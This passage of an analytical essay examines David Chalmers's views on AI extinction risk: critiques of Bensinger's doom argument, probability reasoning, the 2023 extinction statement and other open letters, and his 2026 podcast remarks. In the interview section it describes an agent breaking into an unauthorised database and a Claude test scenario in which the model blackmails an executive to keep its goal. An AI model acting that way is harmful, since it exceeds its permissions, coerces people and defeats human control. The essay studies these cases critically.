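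Readers of his post objected to this step on several grounds. One commenter said that an unaligned AGI would by default be indifferent to human survival, which is far from wanting people dead. Humans run the power stations and chip factories, so before killing them an AI would have to be confident that it could replace everything they do for it. Being as good as a human scientist doesn't give it that confidence.

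This objection only partly undermines Bensinger's claim, because the claim is conditional. The AI kills everyone only if it finds a reliable way to do so without losing much, and its power supply would be a major loss. But the argument now depends mostly on the premise about capabilities, since the AI must be able to run an industrial economy alone as well as defeat humanity.

Another commenter doubted that having goals leads to catastrophic convergence at all. An AI could competently act on its preferences even if they were incomplete, meaning that for some pairs of outcomes it neither prefers one nor counts them as equal. No single utility function then represents what it wants, so it is harder to predict that it will push as far as it can in any direction. The commenter granted that such a system could still be dangerous, because it might strongly prefer something that people would hate.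 But the disagreement is over whether disaster is close to guaranteed, which is harder to show if the AI is not a maximiser.

Commenters also doubted that intelligence alone could give an AI a decisive lead. They argued that new technology takes a lot of trial and error in the physical world, and that extra thinking brings diminishing returns when experiments are the bottleneck. Thorstad makes a similar case against the intelligence explosion. Another reader replied that humans took over most of the planet within millennia, far faster than evolution could have adapted their bodies to it, and that computers run much faster than brains. This is a fair reply to the idea that physical limits keep an AI harmless, but it gives less support to Bensinger's timetable, in which humanity very likely destroys itself within five years of inventing STEM-level AGI, and plausibly within three months or a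 year.

### How doubt compounds

Bensinger anticipated one more objection, to the conditional premise that links the three strong defaults to ruin. A critic could accept all three and still deny that together they make ruin very likely. He suggested either switching to a probabilistic argument or stipulating that "strong default" means strong enough for the conclusion to follow. The stipulation moves the doubt to the first three premises, which become harder to accept because each now has to be close to certain.

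This story depends on four claims: no breakthrough comes in time, early AGIs then do not value human survival, such AGIs want to kill everyone if they can, and they become able to. If someone gives each claim a probability of 0.9, assuming the ones before it are true, the chance that all four hold is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. At 0.8 each, it is about 0.41, so a person can find every claim likely and still think the story will probably not come true. For the whole story to have a probability of 0.9, each claim needs a probability of about 0.974.

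These products are not the whole probability of ruin, because people could also die in ways the four claims leave out. A breakthrough might come and prove inadequate, or someone might use an obedient AI to kill on purpose. The total is the chance that all four claims hold, multiplied by the chance of ruin if they do, plus the chance that at least one fails, multiplied by the chance of ruin in that case. Suppose ruin is certain if all four hold and has a 20% chance otherwise. With 0.8 for each step, the total is 0.41 + 0.59 × 0.2, or about 0.53. (The 20% is only for illustration.)

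Each figure also assumes that the earlier claims are true. If it is very hard to give an AI safe values, it is probably also hard to stop it from seeking power, so someone who accepts one claim should become more confident of the other. People who estimate each claim separately and then multiply will get too low a number. How the argument is divided can also mislead. If someone splits the same reasoning into eight steps and gives each 0.9 out of habit, the product drops to 0.43, although nothing about AI has changed.

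Bensinger's main defence was that the belief never rested on a single chain of argument, so a critic who refutes one of several independent considerations only weakens the case. But Chalmers's worry about the weights still applies. Suppose a person starts at odds of 1 to 9, a 10% chance of ruin, and then finds three pieces of evidence, each three times as likely if ruin is coming as if it isn't. If the three are independent, the odds become 27 to 9, a 75% chance. If all three are really one assumption in different words (that AIs will be relentless maximisers, say), it should count only once, and the chance is 25%. A reader can't tell from a list of considerations which of these situations they are in.

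MIRI's fullest statement of its case since then is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book for a general audience by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They argue largely through parables, and one of the book's three parts is a story about a fictional AI called Sable. This approach may persuade more people than numbered premises would, but it is not the kind of argument Chalmers had asked for.

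## How serious he thinks the danger is: the 2023 statement and the 2026 interview

About a month after he asked Twitter for the argument, Chalmers signed a public warning about human extinction. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* on May 30, 2023. Its signers agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other society-wide risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. According to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the center verified signatures by email or personal contact, so there is little doubt that his is genuine. He seems to have been among the first to sign, since people who discussed the release online picked out his name.

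### What his signature commits him to

Anyone who sincerely signs this sentence must think that AI could cause human extinction, that people can reduce the risk, and that doing so deserves the whole world's attention. The sentence lists AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war without ranking the three.

The sentence leaves open how likely extinction is, when it might happen, how AI would cause it and what anyone should do about it. A signatory could want a ban on advanced AI, a licensing scheme or just more research. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed, and their companies went on building more powerful systems.

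A signatory also doesn't have to think extinction is likely. With about eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths, and a 0.1% chance to 8 million, not counting people who would have been born later. Chalmers reasoned similarly in 2012 about a 1% chance of a singularity.

Signatories gave very different odds. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was then working on safety at OpenAI, had put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 2%. Mattila reports in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* that David Krueger, the AI researcher who first proposed a one-sentence statement, considers extinction "more likely than not" unless governments change course. Chalmers could have agreed with either of them and signed. He had complained that April that he couldn't find a central chain of reasoning behind the case for doom. This is also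 consistent with signing, because a person can think a risk is worth reducing without having seen a convincing argument that disaster is the default.

Krueger wanted a single sentence because more people would agree to it than to a long letter. The Center for AI Safety hoped the statement would make the most severe risks easier to discuss, and would let experts who worried about them know that many others did too. One participant in an online discussion of the release would have preferred a survey of the signatories' probabilities. That would have been far more informative about Chalmers, but some signatories might have declined to give a number.

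Signing such a short statement is weak evidence of what a person believes, even about the one risk it names. Bruce Schneier, a security expert who signed, later wrote on his blog that he had been thinking about the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war and had not focused on the word "extinction". Chalmers might have read the statement just as loosely in 2023, but he brought up extinction himself in the 2026 interview.

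Daniel Dennett also signed the statement. He and Chalmers had disagreed about consciousness for decades. Chalmers holds that explaining everything the brain does would still leave subjective experience unexplained, while Dennett thought it would explain experience too. In their 2019 debate they had also differed over whether people would be content to keep AI as a tool. Their agreement suggests that worry about extinction doesn't depend on either theory of consciousness. It adds little to the technical case, since neither built AI systems. The centre listed them next to each other under "Other Notable Figures", its heading for most signatories who were not AI scientists.

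### The main objection to the statement

Critics mostly objected that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm AI is already doing. Human Rights Watch, for example, wanted scientists to focus on known risks instead of speculative ones. Timnit Gebru, a researcher on the social harms of AI, criticised warnings about runaway machines from the "same people who have poured billions of dollars into these companies". Other critics suspected a commercial motive, since such warnings make a company's products sound powerful and may lead to regulation that only large companies can afford.

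Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, answered that societies can manage several risks at once. In the center's press release, he listed malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment as immediate risks that also need to be dealt with. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the two concerns exclude each other, but it is weaker on the problem of limited attention, since the signed statement mentions no present harms. His reply doesn't settle the empirical question of whether the warning took attention or money away from those harms.

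The suspicion about motives is somewhat plausible for the executives, but hardly so for Chalmers, a philosophy professor with no AI company to protect. He had also been writing that AI could end the human race since 2010, when there was no such industry to promote.

### Other open letters

Two other campaigns asked for something more specific. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023) called on every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. More than 31,000 people signed. The best known were Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak and Yuval Noah Harari.

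In October 2025 the same nonprofit, the Future of Life Institute, launched its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which goes further. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that this can be done safely and under control, and the public strongly supports it. By 2026 it had more than 134,000 signatures. Chalmers is not among the signatories highlighted in the institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* or quoted in Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. But these are only a few dozen famous signatories, so his absence is no evidence that he refused to sign.

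It is unclear whether he signed the pause letter, the superintelligence statement or the institute's Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026. Another letter came from 1,367 researchers and engineers at frontier AI labs, according to AInauten's *Experts are warning*. Chalmers is a philosopher at New York University and doesn't work at such a lab, so his absence from that letter is not evidence of his views.

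His signature would matter more on any of the first three than it does on the 2023 sentence, because it would show what he wants done. Someone who puts extinction at 5% might support a ban on superintelligence, or might think a ban would fail and leave the field to less careful developers. Chalmers's doubts in 2019 about a principle against arms races concerned whether such agreements work, and they don't show whether he would support one.

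### His judgement in June 2026

In his interview with Chris Hayes for *Why Is This Happening?*, Chalmers spoke much more directly about danger. After saying that AI would eventually equal or beat the best humans at many things, he himself raised the question of whether this would be good for human beings. He was "much less inclined to be optimistic" about that, which seemed to surprise Hayes.

He called the risks "enormous" and started with control. He said that systems more intelligent than people will be very difficult to control, and that having some control will be very important once they have that much power. He found it "too easy" to think of scenarios in which events get out of hand. The worst case he named was human extinction.

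He then described a future in which everyone survives, but machines do all the labour and there is very little that humans can do better. He thought this could easily lead to a "rampant loss of meaning and purpose" in people's lives. Solving the control problem would not remove this worry, because AI systems that did exactly what their owners asked could still bring about such a future by being better and cheaper than people at nearly everything.

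He also called the benefits enormous: cures for all kinds of diseases, an end to poverty and great advances in science. As a theorist, he found the subject tremendously exciting, but because of the downsides he found it "very difficult to be optimistic, on balance, about the practical consequences".

A judgement "on balance" depends on how bad the outcomes are as well as how likely they are, so his remark doesn't show that he thinks things will probably go badly, though he may think so. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a good outcome is worth 1 unit, extinction is worth −20, and nothing else can happen. If the chance of extinction is 10%, the expected value is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20, or −1.1. Someone who accepted these numbers would think a good outcome nine times as likely as extinction and still have no reason for optimism on balance. The expected value is negative whenever the chance of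 extinction is above about 4.8%.

The remark is even harder to interpret because it also concerns the loss of meaning. Chalmers might think extinction is quite unlikely and the end of useful human work quite likely, and be gloomy mainly about the end of work. The reverse is also possible.

His case about control is also only a sketch. That disasters are easy to imagine is poor evidence that they are likely, since people can imagine many ways for almost any large project to fail. Even if AI systems are hard to control, catastrophe follows only if they do something catastrophic when nobody controls them. In 2023 Chalmers wanted others to spell out steps like this one, though it would be unfair to expect a formal argument from him in the last two minutes of a podcast.

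### Why harm does not require a conscious machine

Chalmers had given part of the missing step a few minutes earlier, after Hayes described the familiar dystopia in which machines become very intelligent and conscious, acquire a will of their own and take over. Chalmers said free will was a deep mystery, then turned to whether AI systems have goals at all.

A basic language model such as GPT-3 has, at most, the goal of predicting the next piece of text. Once developers began rewarding models for more than prediction, the models could be said to pursue a wider range of goals. Chalmers wasn't sure this counted as a genuine will, because humans gave the models those goals, but he pointed out that evolution may have programmed human goals in much the same way.

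The danger arises when a system pursues its trained goals in a situation that its developers did not foresee. Suppose someone asks an AI agent for information that sits in a database it has no permission to open. The agent breaks in and returns with the data. It has done what its user asked, and nothing in the story requires it to feel anything or to resent anyone. (The unofficial transcript gives this example to Chalmers. Even if the transcriber confused the two speakers, he went on to offer a similar one.)

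Chalmers's other example was a test scenario in which, as he remembered it, a version of Claude had the goal of maintaining American competitiveness. A new technology officer at the company was going to undermine that goal. The system blackmailed the officer, apparently because it found no other way to keep pursuing its goal. This is a small case of instrumental convergence, since the blackmail was only a means to the system's goal.

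Hayes offered a different explanation. He said that a language model completes stories, and that the testers had planted an email about the officer's mistress, much as a playwright puts a loaded gun on stage in the first act. In his view, the model used the email because that fit the kind of story it had been given. Chalmers agreed at once.

Neither explanation involves consciousness, but they lead to different expectations. If the model was pursuing a goal, similar behaviour should appear wherever blackmail would help it, including in offices with no dramatic clues. If it was completing a story, the test may reflect how the testers wrote the scenario more than what the model would do at work. The difference matters little to the person being blackmailed, because an agent with access to real email can do real damage either way.

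Chalmers's view here fits his 2010 decision to define intelligence by behaviour alone. In the same interview he said that consciousness raises a separate moral problem about what people might do to the machines. He cited the view, which he traced to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, that anything that can suffer deserves some moral concern. He imagined people looking back in 50 years and asking whether they had treated AI systems wrongly. When he discussed the overall balance, however, he spoke only about the consequences for humans.

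### Compared with 2010

In 2026 he listed almost exactly the same benefits as in the 2010 paper, in the same order: curing disease, ending poverty and advancing science. Extinction is the first danger in both lists. He did not repeat his earlier worries about warring machines and the power to destroy the planet, and instead named the loss of work and meaning. The omissions are weak evidence that his views changed, since the 2026 answer was spoken and lasted about a minute.

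In 2010 Chalmers declined to settle whether an intelligence explosion would be good or bad, partly because he was uncertain about values. He called the replacement of humanity plausibly bad, but only from a human point of view. In 2026 he gave the less hopeful answer, but to the narrower question of whether AI would be good *for human beings*, which avoids the uncertainty about values. His view has therefore probably changed, but by less than it first appears.

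He didn't explain it. Faster progress is an obvious possible reason, because it leaves less time to work out how to control these systems, and he had just been talking about how fast AI was moving. The examples of models misbehaving may also have influenced him. He may also be willing to give a rough verdict when a podcast host asks for one, even on a question where he would suspend judgement in a journal.

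### No figure for extinction

People who work on AI often state their worry as "p(doom)", their best guess at the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cautions that there is no scientific way to determine these odds, and that people use "doom" differently. Some mean literal extinction, while others include lesser disasters.

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. His statement followed the public resignation of Jacob Coxon, a colleague who accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Hubinger was unusually specific in giving an event, a deadline and a minimum probability, so other people can dispute the estimate or ask whether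 his employer's conduct makes sense in light of it. But humanity's survival to 2036 would be only weak evidence against his estimate, because it is compatible with an almost 90% chance of survival.

Chalmers has named the event but has not given a deadline or a probability for it. "Enormous" presumably rules out a chance of one in a billion, but someone who put the chance at 2% could use the word as naturally as someone who put it at 60%. He had offered rough numbers for machine consciousness, so he isn't opposed to giving them on principle. Hayes did not ask him for a probability of extinction, and the interview ended with the "enormous" answer.
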